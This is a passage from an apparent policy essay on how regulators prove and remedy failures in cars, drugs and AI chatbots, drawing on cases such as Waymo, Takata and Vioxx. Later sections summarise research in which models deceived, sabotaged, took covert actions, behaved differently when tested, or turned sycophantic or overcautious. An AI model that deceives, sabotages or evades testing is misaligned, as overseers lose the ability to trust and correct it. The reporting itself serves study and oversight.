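Mashaw and Harfst have argued since the 1980s that American courts made safety rules hard to adopt and recalls easy to order, and that NHTSA shifted toward recalls in response. Congress had created the agency mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to develop safer cars, but NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases in its first decade of litigation. In the best-known loss, *Chrysler* (1972), a court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic protection because the agency had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Judges also wanted evidence that a new technology worked on real roads, which the agency could not easily supply for equipment that carmakers had not yet installed.

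In recall cases over roughly the same period, judges accepted proof based on performance. Mashaw and Harfst say that NHTSA had largely given up writing rules by the mid-1980s. When it resumed writing them in the 2000s, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. For example, 98 per cent of the electronic stability control systems already in use met its 2007 standard. Mashaw and Harfst regret the shift from rules to recalls, partly because they doubt that recalls do much for road safety.

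This history could support starting with narrow cases, since judges seem more willing to accept a case about proven failures than a rule about future ones. It also suggests that an agency may choose recalls because they are easier to defend, even where a rule would save more lives.

The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's rulemaking record does not fit this account (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). The agency issued an average of 56 rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. If the 1972 losses had frightened it, it should have issued fewer. Proposals for new rules fell most sharply after October 1974, when Congress overrode an unpopular rule that kept cars from starting until people fastened their seat belts.

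Coglianese also found that courts had ruled on only 23 challenges to NHTSA's safety rules since 1967, and that the agency had won completely in 61 per cent of them. He estimated that any one rule had about a 2 per cent chance of ending in a court decision. A loss could also be fixed fairly quickly, as when NHTSA reissued the airbag rule with a better description of the dummy in about nine months. Recalls did not rise as the theory predicts, either. The number that the agency initiated over defects fell after its 1972 losses, rose briefly around the time it won the recall cases, and then fell for several years.

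Coglianese suggests other reasons for the decline in rules. A new agency has to write rules for brakes, windscreens and everything else in its first years, so it has fewer left to write later. Public support had also weakened, and NHTSA's budget for operations and research had fallen since 1972.

Mashaw and Harfst reply that few companies sued in later years because NHTSA had stopped issuing rules that companies would want to challenge. In the thirty years before their 2017 article, the agency faced only seven challenges to its rules, none from a major carmaker. They also doubt that official figures can separate the recalls NHTSA caused from those that manufacturers began themselves, because a manufacturer may start a recall to avoid an investigation.

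Coglianese's figures are strong evidence against a sudden retreat after 1972. They explain less about why the later rules required so little of the industry, and the reply is convincing on that point. Congress, budgets and the courts probably all played a part. Judges may not always prefer cases to rules, but an AI agency can expect them to demand different evidence for each.

Very few recall disputes reach a judge. Mashaw and Harfst quote a retired NHTSA enforcement lawyer who wrote in 2001 that manufacturers had not gone to court over a defect finding since the early rulings, and that in a confrontation "the manufacturer blinks first". Even when GM won the X-car case, the publicity hurt its sales. The claim that narrow cases survive in court therefore depends on a handful of old decisions and a great many settlements. The settlements show that companies would rather not fight, which is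 useful to an agency, but they don't show that the agency would win in court.

### How the FTC proves unfairness and deception

The FTC cannot order a recall for a defect, so it has to fit an AI failure into its general tests of unfairness and deception. The unfairness test requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

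A practice can cause substantial injury by doing a little harm to many people or serious harm to a few. Lost money and risks to health count. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, emotional distress usually does not count on its own, so the agency would have a weaker case against a chatbot that upsets its users than against one that persuades them to stop taking medication. The FTC can act before anyone is harmed, but it must then convince a judge that harm is likely.

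Whether consumers can avoid the injury depends largely on what they know. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes may help someone check a recipe, but it will do much less for a user who is losing touch with reality, because that person may be unable to recognise the mistake. On the last part of the test, the company can point to everyone the product helps and to the cost of changing it. A narrow case has an advantage here because the FTC doesn't have to weigh the harm against all the chatbot's benefits. If it challenges only the reinforcement of delusions, the company has to explain what good that does, or what useful behaviour the chatbot would lose without it.

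The FTC can prove deception without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. Both false claims and misleading omissions can count. If a company advertises that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, investigators can ask what evidence it had. This is often the easiest case to prove, but the company may be able to comply by changing only the advertisement and not the chatbot.

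Repeated failures can also defeat the argument that a company did not know what the law required. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued Wyndham over its poor security. Wyndham said it had no fair notice of the standard it had to meet. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2015, reasoning that Wyndham should have realised by the second attack at the latest that a court could find its security inadequate. A company whose chatbot keeps making the same dangerous mistake would be in a similar position, at least after it learned of the earlier incidents.

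### LabMD and the wording of an order

An agency that proves its case still needs an order that a court can enforce. An employee at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file containing personal information about 9,300 patients. The FTC could have limited its case to the program, but it alleged that LabMD's data security as a whole was unreasonable. In 2016 it ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme.

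In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but they objected that the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would call an expert to say whether some security measure was reasonable, and the order would give the trial judge no standard for choosing between them. The trial judge would in effect be managing the company's computer security. The Eleventh Circuit added that a complaint confined to the file-sharing program might have led to a narrow, easily enforced order requiring LabMD to stop employees installing unauthorised software.

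The decision binds courts in only three states. But a company can appeal an FTC order anywhere it does business, so most large AI companies could take their case to the Eleventh Circuit. The FTC has since written more detailed data security orders.

*LabMD* is probably the best legal argument for bringing a narrow case. An order to "make the chatbot reasonably safe" would invite the same objection. Ordering the company never to let its chatbot reinforce a delusion would be specific, but no company can guarantee that a language model will never do something. A workable order might specify a set of test conversations and a maximum failure rate, and require the company to meet that limit before each new release.

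The Eleventh Circuit would have accepted an order that dealt only with the file-sharing program, but that order would have left any other hole in LabMD's security open. The most specific order may be the easiest for a judge to enforce, but it may also be the easiest for a company to satisfy without fixing the underlying problem.

### Supreme Court limits on money and deference

In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to obtain refunds for consumers. The agency can still get refunds for breaches of its rules. Otherwise, it generally has to complete its own proceedings and then prove to a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is hard to prove when a company released a chatbot without understanding how it would behave.

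In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to fine people for securities fraud, because the defendants had a right to a jury. The FTC already had to go to federal court for penalties, so the ruling changes less for it than for agencies that impose fines themselves. But any agency that has to persuade a jury has another reason to keep its case simple, because jurors can judge whether a car ran a red light far more easily than whether a company properly managed the risks of a general-purpose model.

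The same month, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. NHTSA loses less from this than it might seem, because courts had already worked out the meaning of "defect" on their own. In *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit refused to defer to a theory that the government's lawyers had raised in the lawsuit but the agency had never adopted. *Loper Bright* is a bigger obstacle for an agency that wants to stretch an old statute to cover a new kind of AI risk than for one that brings a case about a familiar wrong.

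### The European procedure for risky systems

Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority can order changes to an AI system without first proving to a judge that the system has failed. It can begin once it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as a product's potential to cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, so the authority can start from a concern about what the system can do. As in *Wheels*, the company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming misuse it should have expected.

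The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, and the other countries must then restrict the system too. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months to decide whether the measure was justified.

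The authority can issue an order against a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act if it finds that the system still presents a risk. Similarly, under American vehicle law, a car can meet all the federal safety standards and still have a defect. But NHTSA would have to prove the defect with evidence of failures or tests, and a maker that refused a recall would get a full trial. In Europe the authority can act first, and the company then has to challenge the order.

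That makes it easier for a European authority to deal with a danger that has not yet produced a pattern. The authority must still state the exact grounds for its order, keep the order proportionate and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond. These requirements are easier to meet when the authority can name the behaviour and show how often it occurs. The rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so the courts have not yet decided how much evidence of risk is enough when nothing has gone wrong.

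## What remedies achieve

An agency can win its case and still prevent very little harm. How much it prevents depends on how much harm the failure was causing, how many of the products get the remedy, and how often the remedy works. Any new harm the remedy causes reduces the net benefit. If a defect causes 1 per cent of crashes, two-thirds of owners get the repair, and the repair always works, the recall prevents about 0.7 per cent of crashes.

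### Whether recalls reduce crashes

Mashaw and Harfst conclude that recalls have had "no demonstrable systemic effect" on vehicle safety. Some recalls may well have saved lives, but nobody has measured what the programme achieves as a whole. NHTSA's own advisory council made this complaint in 1976, and Mashaw and Harfst found that little had changed forty years later. They doubt that the benefits are large, because defects cause few crashes. They cite a figure of under 1 per cent of crashes for 2014, excluding failures due to poor maintenance. The figure comes from the head of a carmakers' trade association, who had reason to prefer a low number, but NHTSA has also reported that defects rarely cause crashes.

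If the share is that small, even a very successful recall would not visibly change national figures. Takata's airbag inflators had killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Well over 30,000 people die on American roads in a typical year.

The share of failures that recalls can fix should be larger for AI. Drivers cause most crashes today because they do most of the driving. When software drives, its mistakes are product failures that a recall can fix.

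Mashaw and Harfst estimate that recalls cost more than $4 billion a year. They start from an NHTSA estimate of $100 per vehicle and an average of 21 million vehicles a year, then assume that indirect costs, such as a fall in the company's share price, are at least as large. They also assume that every owner brings the car in, so the true cost is probably lower. The US transport department valued a life saved at nearly $10 million in 2016. At that value, recalls would have to prevent about 400 deaths a year to justify a cost of $4 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of road deaths. The number would be lower if recalls also prevented many injuries.

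*Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* (McDonald, 2009) points out that driving to the dealer carries its own risk. McDonald, then a lawyer for Volkswagen, assumed that 30 million recalled vehicles would each make a 20-mile round trip, and calculated that these trips would kill 4.32 people a year. At the fatality rate McDonald used, 1.44 per 100 million miles, the answer should be 8.64. Either number is small compared with total road deaths, but the risk is a fair objection to trivial recalls, such as one McDonald mentions for a seat-belt chime that stopped a fraction of a second too soon.

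Two economists, Hugo Benítez-Silva and Yong-Kyun Bae, tried to measure the benefit of vehicle recalls directly. Their accident records did not follow the same drivers from year to year, so they grouped drivers by vehicle model and followed the groups, a method known as a synthetic panel. Their 2005 paper, *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, estimated that a 10 per cent rise in a model's recall rate cut its accidents by around 2 per cent. The version published in 2011 lowered the estimate to between 0.78 and 1.6 per cent.

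Mashaw and Harfst say this study found that recalls may cut accidents involving affected vehicles by 10 per cent. The published estimates reach 10 per cent only if one scales them up about tenfold and assumes that the effect stays proportional.

The study's details give some reason to believe that repairs helped. The effect was stronger for recalls classed as hazardous, and for injury accidents in which the vehicle was more likely to be at fault. It was much weaker for accidents that damaged only property. In a follow-up, *The effects of automobile recalls on the severity of accidents*, the same economists found that injuries became less severe after a recall of a new model.

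McDonald was criticising the 2005 version, which credited recalls with 20 per cent fewer crashes among repaired vehicles. The repair may not explain the difference, because owners who answer a recall notice may be more careful and may drive less as the car ages. This problem applies to the published version too. McDonald also argued that national deaths should have dropped in years with large recalls. This is less persuasive, because a real benefit could be too small to see. But if defects cause about 1 per cent of crashes, it is hard to see how repairing them could prevent 10 or 20 per cent, unless the recalled models were far worse than average.

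A study of vehicle fires found a smaller and more believable effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which insurers fund, compared insurance claims for fires that did not follow a crash. Cars with fire-related defects had 23 per cent more of these claims than other cars before a recall and 12 per cent more afterwards, according to Insurance Journal's *How seriously should a vehicle owner take a recall notice?* (2014). The recalls therefore removed about half of the extra risk. Such fires are rare, at about 2.6 claims per 10,000 insured cars a year, so the recalls prevented roughly one claim a year for every 35,000 cars. HLDI thought some of the remaining risk might come from cars that were never repaired.

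### How many products get the repair

Mashaw and Harfst give a completion rate of 75 per cent. More recent figures are mostly lower. For recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, makers had repaired an average of 65.8 per cent of vehicles after five quarters of reporting, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). The rate is around 87 per cent for cars up to three years old. Their owners still visit the dealer, and the maker still has their addresses. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), whose measure includes trucks and buses, gives yearly averages between 61.5 per cent for 2021 recalls and 73.4 per cent for 2024 recalls.

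Recall completion rates are much lower when the remedy is delayed. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a rate of roughly 80 per cent when the remedy is ready within 60 days, and roughly 50 per cent when it takes more than a year. Older cars and shortages of parts may explain some of that gap. All these rates rest on the manufacturers' own counts, which NHTSA says it cannot verify.

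NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls fixed by over-the-air software updates have very high completion rates because owners need to do so little. Getting updates installed is harder when owners must go to a dealer, as Hyundai and Kia found. Many of their cars lacked an electronic immobiliser, and from 2020 thieves learned from social media how to start them without a key. In February 2023 the companies began offering a free update that stops the engine from starting without the key.

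HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared updated cars with eligible cars that had not had the update, allowing for differences in model, location and driver. The updated cars had 46 per cent fewer theft claims and 52 per cent fewer claims for theft of the whole car. They also had 50 per cent more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in and caused damage but could not start the engine. By December 2024 only 41 per cent of the eligible Hyundais in HLDI's records had the update.

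The update protected a car only if the driver locked the doors with the key fob, and many people use the switch on the door instead, as IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) explains. Thefts of cars without the update also fell in late 2024. Thieves may have lost interest in the models altogether. If so, the comparison understates what the update achieved.

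### The antidepressant warning

A drug regulator can warn doctors and patients about a product's risks while leaving it on sale. In October 2004 the FDA told the makers of antidepressants to add its strongest type of warning, printed in a black box, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency had pooled 24 short trials with about 4,400 young patients. None of the patients killed themselves, but about 4 per cent of those taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those taking a placebo.

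The FDA wanted doctors to weigh the risk and watch patients closely, especially in the first weeks, not to stop prescribing. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults up to age 24 and added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

Elaine Morrato and colleagues reported in 2008 that fewer than 5 per cent of young patients saw a doctor as often as the FDA had recommended, and that monitoring had not improved after the warning. Prescribing, however, fell sharply. In a 2014 *BMJ* study of records from 11 health plans, Christine Lu and colleagues found that by the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 per cent below the level that earlier trends predicted. It was also 14.5 per cent lower among older adults, whom the warning did not cover.

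Researchers still dispute whether suicidal behaviour then increased. Lu and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22 per cent among adolescents and 34 per cent among young adults, again relative to the trend, and took this as a sign of more suicide attempts. They found no change in deaths by suicide. Catherine Barber and colleagues at Harvard replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many are accidental or recreational, and that other national data showed no rise in self-harm. In 2020 Lu's group used a longer run of national death records and estimated nearly 6,000 additional suicides among people aged 10 to 24 by 2010. A 2024 review led by Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on both of Lu's studies, concluded that the better-designed research consistently indicated less care and more harm.

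The fall in treatment is well established. Any effect on suicide deaths is much less certain, because the warning reached the whole country at once, leaving no comparable group of young Americans who weren't exposed to it. The financial crisis, changes in drug use and the spread of social media came within a few years of the warning and could also have affected suicide rates.

An agency that wants to stop a chatbot from reinforcing delusions could make a similar mistake. A company worried about penalties may train its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions mental illness, which would prevent some dangerous answers but also turn away people who wanted help finding a doctor. The agency would see fewer failures and might never learn about those people unless it had decided beforehand to count them.

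### Remedies for AI products

The most thorough remedy for a chatbot is usually to train the model further. When the company runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the old version for every user within hours. Unlike car owners in a recall, users don't have to do anything, so the completion rate can approach 100 per cent. But business customers may have built their products on an older version that the company still offers, and people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running them whatever the company does.

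Further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and a harmful side effect reaches every user at once. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, combined several changes, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its standard tests. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI first reduced the problem by editing the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version, which took about a day.

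A filter is a separate program that reads the user's message or the model's answer and blocks it if it matches a forbidden category, without changing the model itself. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such filters against 10,000 prompts written to extract dangerous information, mostly about chemical weapons. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while refusals in ordinary use rose by about 0.4 percentage points, or about 40,000 extra refusals per 10 million conversations.

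Filters work best when the forbidden content is recognisable from a short passage, like a recipe for nerve gas. A filter for replies that reinforce delusions would have to read much more of the conversation, and it would make more mistakes. For example, "You're right to be worried" is a good answer to someone who has found a lump but a dangerous one to someone who has a delusion that relatives are poisoning them.

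An age check protects only the people it keeps away from the product, so it does nothing for an adult user with delusions. Even a fairly accurate check makes many errors when a product has millions of users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 1 million of them under 18, and the check is right 90 per cent of the time for both children and adults. It lets 100,000 children through and wrongly stops 900,000 adults, who must then prove their age or leave. The check may still be worthwhile if the danger to children is serious.

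Changing a claim in an advertisement costs little, and the agency can confirm the change by reading the advertisement. The change helps people who would have chosen the product because of the claim, but someone who already talks to the chatbot every night will probably never see the new wording.

Withdrawing a product ends the failure on that service, but removes everything useful the product did. Users may also move to a rival that is no safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. An agency that orders a withdrawal should expect similar complaints and find out where the users go.

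### What a clean test proves

After an update, the agency needs to know how often the failure still happens. The calculation is the same as for estimating a car's maximum death rate from miles driven without a death. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Even so, the failure could still occur in as many as 10,000 of the next 10 million relevant conversations.

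| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) | Failures still possible in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

These figures are upper limits, so the real number could be zero. The result can still be good evidence that the remedy worked. A chatbot that failed in 60 of 2,000 tests before the update would have failed about 300,000 times in 10 million conversations. Cutting that to 10,000 or fewer prevents at least 96 per cent of the failures. Whether the agency should accept the remaining failures depends on how badly a single one can hurt someone.

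The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but test conversations often aren't. Investigators might write 30 scenarios and reword each of them 100 times to get 3,000 tests. If all the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the agency has learned little more than it would from 30 tests, and the upper limit is nearly 10 per cent. It would do better to write many more scenarios and reword each one fewer times. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

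The agency should therefore check real use as well. The company could run a program over its stored conversations to flag possible failures. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million conversations are real failures, and the program catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 109,000 conversations, of which only 9,000, or one in 12, would be real failures. Nobody could read them all, but reviewers could read a random 1,000 and estimate how many of the flagged conversations are real failures. They would also need to read some unflagged conversations to find out what the program misses. Users would have a strong claim to privacy, so the company should remove names and limit who can read the text.

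An AI company can also run a comparison that was impossible for antidepressants, by giving the update to a random half of its users for two weeks and leaving the other half on the old version. Because the groups are random, any large difference between them is probably due to the update. This includes side effects, such as people abandoning conversations when they need help. Half the users would have to wait for the update, so this isn't suitable for a failure that is likely to kill someone soon.

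### Whether a fix carries over to related behaviour

A narrow remedy would be worth much more if repairing one behaviour also improved its neighbours. Research from 2025 suggests that this sometimes happens.

After Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, the model gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers at OpenAI later traced this kind of change to a few patterns inside the model that were also active when it imitated villains. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. The bad answers on many subjects seem to have had a common cause, so a small amount of further training could correct most of them together.

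Other failures that look alike can have separate causes. Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues studied two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user too much. They found that models represent the two differently, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one with little effect on the other. A company that stops its chatbot from overpraising bad poems may therefore have done nothing about its agreement with delusions. This is another reason not to treat "too agreeable" as a single failure class.

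A fix may also fail to carry over to other settings. In an experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, after which it began to deceive and sabotage in other situations. They then gave it standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so an agency that tested it only in chat would have closed the case too early. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

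Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI had more success with a broader fix, training models to reason about a written set of principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation unlike the training examples. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking rules, in 13 per cent of tests before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from the model more often recognising that it was being tested. A few serious failures remained.

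OpenAI took a similarly broad approach to delusions in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the share of answers that met the company's standard rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. An outside agency would need its own test before relying on the result. But disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, which suggests that a company can fix a class of failures as broad as delusions without writing a separate rule for each one.

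These experiments used different models and failures, so an agency can't predict from them how far a particular fix will spread. It can measure this by testing related behaviour before and after the update. If the case concerns delusions about poisoning, investigators could also test delusions about surveillance, the same conversations in another language or by voice, and an agent that can send messages on the user's behalf. They should also test requests from people who need ordinary help with a mental illness, to check that the chatbot hasn't started turning them away. The agency can write these tests into the order so that the company has to report the results with those for the original failure.

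## Why failures return after a case is closed

Testing related behaviour can catch some failures before an agency closes a case, but others come back months or years later. The fix may have been incomplete, or the failure class may have had a deeper cause. The maker may have replaced the product with something equally harmful, or other makers may have kept selling the same product. Investigators need to know which happened before they act again. If they mistake a deeper cause for an incomplete fix, for example, they may order the same ineffective fix twice.

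### Incomplete fixes: Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a single media report. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

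Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month. The company's software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August update had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo installed a correction in all its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

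So far this was close to an ideal narrow case. Waymo had identified the cause and updated every car within eight weeks of the first known incident.

The violations continued, and by late November the Austin school district had documented 19 and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In early December the district provided seven buses for a four-hour test. A district official told School Transportation News, in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, that two or three more violations followed. By 23 January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation, the district had counted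 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the later incidents was caused by a person's mistake rather than the software mistake that the November update had corrected. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles passed the same bus, which slightly supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

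On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query still appears to be open, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

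NHTSA also treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Without that total, readers can't tell much from the word "most" about how well the update worked. The faulty software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it. Almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If each period had the same number of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by about four-fifths. School holidays would make the true improvement smaller, while growth in the miles Waymo's cars drive would make it larger. An outsider would need the date of each incident and the mileage to tell which effect was bigger.

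The agency can at least examine the later incidents in the same case, because it defined the failure by what the cars did around school buses. If it had defined the failure as errors caused by the August update, the case would not have covered the remote assistant's mistake.

Waymo has been more cautious about a different failure. In 2026 it recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a filing that followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways. The Austin district had asked for a similar precaution during school travel times, and that precaution would have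 protected children whatever the cause turned out to be.

### Deeper causes: Takata's airbags

Honda's first American recall of Takata airbag inflators, in November 2008, covered 3,940 cars. According to a timeline from the U.S. House of Representatives (2015), the recall was so small because Takata had traced the problem to a pressing operation at its plant in Moses Lake, Washington, which it believed had produced faulty propellant between 2000 and 2002.

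Two more inflators ruptured in the spring of 2009, both in cars outside the recall, and one killed a driver in Oklahoma. Honda enlarged the recall in June and again in July. Partly because of these expansions, NHTSA opened a recall query that November into how Honda had chosen which cars to recall. It closed the query the following May without demanding more from Honda.

Takata kept blaming particular production mistakes. In 2010 Honda, Toyota and Nissan recalled passenger-side inflators in other countries because workers had left out some of the propellant wafers, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NTSB to Release Long-Awaited Tire Safety Recommendations*, a collection of posts by a vehicle safety consultancy. When inflators began to rupture in cars from more manufacturers, Takata argued that only hot, humid states needed recalls. Each explanation implied that the danger was confined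 to certain models, years or regions, but inflators outside those limits ruptured each time.

| Date | US recalls covered | How the companies or NHTSA set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 3,940 Hondas | One pressing fault at one plant |
| End of 2011 | About 2.5 million Hondas | Driver-side inflators in more models and years |
| March 2015 | 11.5 million vehicles from ten makers | Many recalls limited to humid regions |
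| November 2015 | 23 million inflators in 19 million vehicles | National recalls of certain inflators |
| May 2016 | 28.8 million inflators, plus an estimated 35 to 40 million more | All frontal inflators with the propellant and no drying agent |

The common cause was the propellant, a form of ammonium nitrate that burns too fast once moisture and swings in temperature have degraded it. Inflators were more dangerous in humid states, as Takata said, but mainly because they became unsafe sooner there. The same inflators were ageing in drier states too.

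In May 2015, Takata acknowledged a defect and agreed to national recalls (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects*, 2015). That November, NHTSA acted on the propellant itself through a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a trial. Takata had to stop making inflators with that propellant. It also had to recall every such inflator on the road unless it could prove that they were safe or show why they ruptured (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT Imposes Largest Civil Penalty in NHTSA's History on Takata*, 2015). The order shifted the burden of proof to Takata, since investigators had previously needed evidence of danger to add each new group of cars.

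Three independent investigations confirmed the cause by May 2016, and NHTSA expanded the recalls again. In earlier recalls, dealers had replaced some inflators with new ones of the same type, and the expansion included these "like-for-like replacements", as NHTSA calls them. Safety Research & Strategies describes a Florida woman whose inflator Honda had replaced in the 2009 recall. She alleged that the replacement exploded in a moderate crash in 2014 and left her quadriplegic. Honda recalled her car again four days after the crash.

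US deaths linked to the ruptures reached seven by November 2015 and ten by May 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2016) and its earlier announcement. By February 2026 the toll was at least 28, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that Stellantis was telling owners of about 225,000 older vehicles not to drive them until they had new airbags. NHTSA could have prevented some of these deaths by widening the recall sooner. Others happened in cars that had already been recalled but not repaired.

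An AI company could make the same mistake as Takata. Suppose a chatbot starts reinforcing delusions after an update, and the company restores the previous version. If training on the same kind of ratings led both versions to agree with users, the older one may still reinforce delusions for the same reason, though less often.

### Harmful substitutes: Vioxx and its drug class

When furniture makers stopped using one flame retardant, they replaced it with another from the same broad family. Doctors and patients can make a similar switch when a company withdraws a drug they rely on.

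Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. In a trial of nearly 2,600 people, patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on a placebo. Vioxx was one of the COX-2 inhibitors, which block an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation but largely spare a related enzyme that protects the stomach. Pfizer sold two others in the United States, Celebrex and Bextra. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac block both enzymes to varying degrees. Vioxx patients still had arthritis, so many were likely to switch to one of these drugs.

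In December 2004 another trial found that high doses of Celebrex also increased heart risks. Two months later the FDA's advisers concluded that all three COX-2 inhibitors did. In April 2005, a little over six months after the first drug was withdrawn, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, which could also cause severe skin reactions. It allowed Celebrex to stay on sale, but told the makers of all prescription anti-inflammatory painkillers, old and new, to add a boxed warning about heart risks and stomach bleeding.

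Merck's successor to Vioxx, Arcoxia, was another COX-2 inhibitor, which it already sold in more than 60 countries. In April 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 1 against approving it, and the agency rejected it. An agency that relies on enforcement would usually have had to wait for Merck to sell the drug in the United States and then open a new case.

The class warning was useful but imprecise. In 2013 an international group of researchers pooled hundreds of trials and found that COX-2 inhibitors and high-dose diclofenac each increased major heart and circulatory events by about 40 per cent. High-dose naproxen did not appear to increase them. A Vioxx patient who switched to diclofenac may have gained little, while one who switched to naproxen probably became safer. Both drugs carried the boxed warning, so a patient could not have learned of this difference from the warning alone.

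When an AI agency gets a model withdrawn, the company will usually offer users another of its own models. If that model learned from similar text and similar ratings, it may reinforce delusions just as often. The agency can use its order to require the company to run the same tests on the replacement before moving users to it.

### Other makers: infant inclined sleepers

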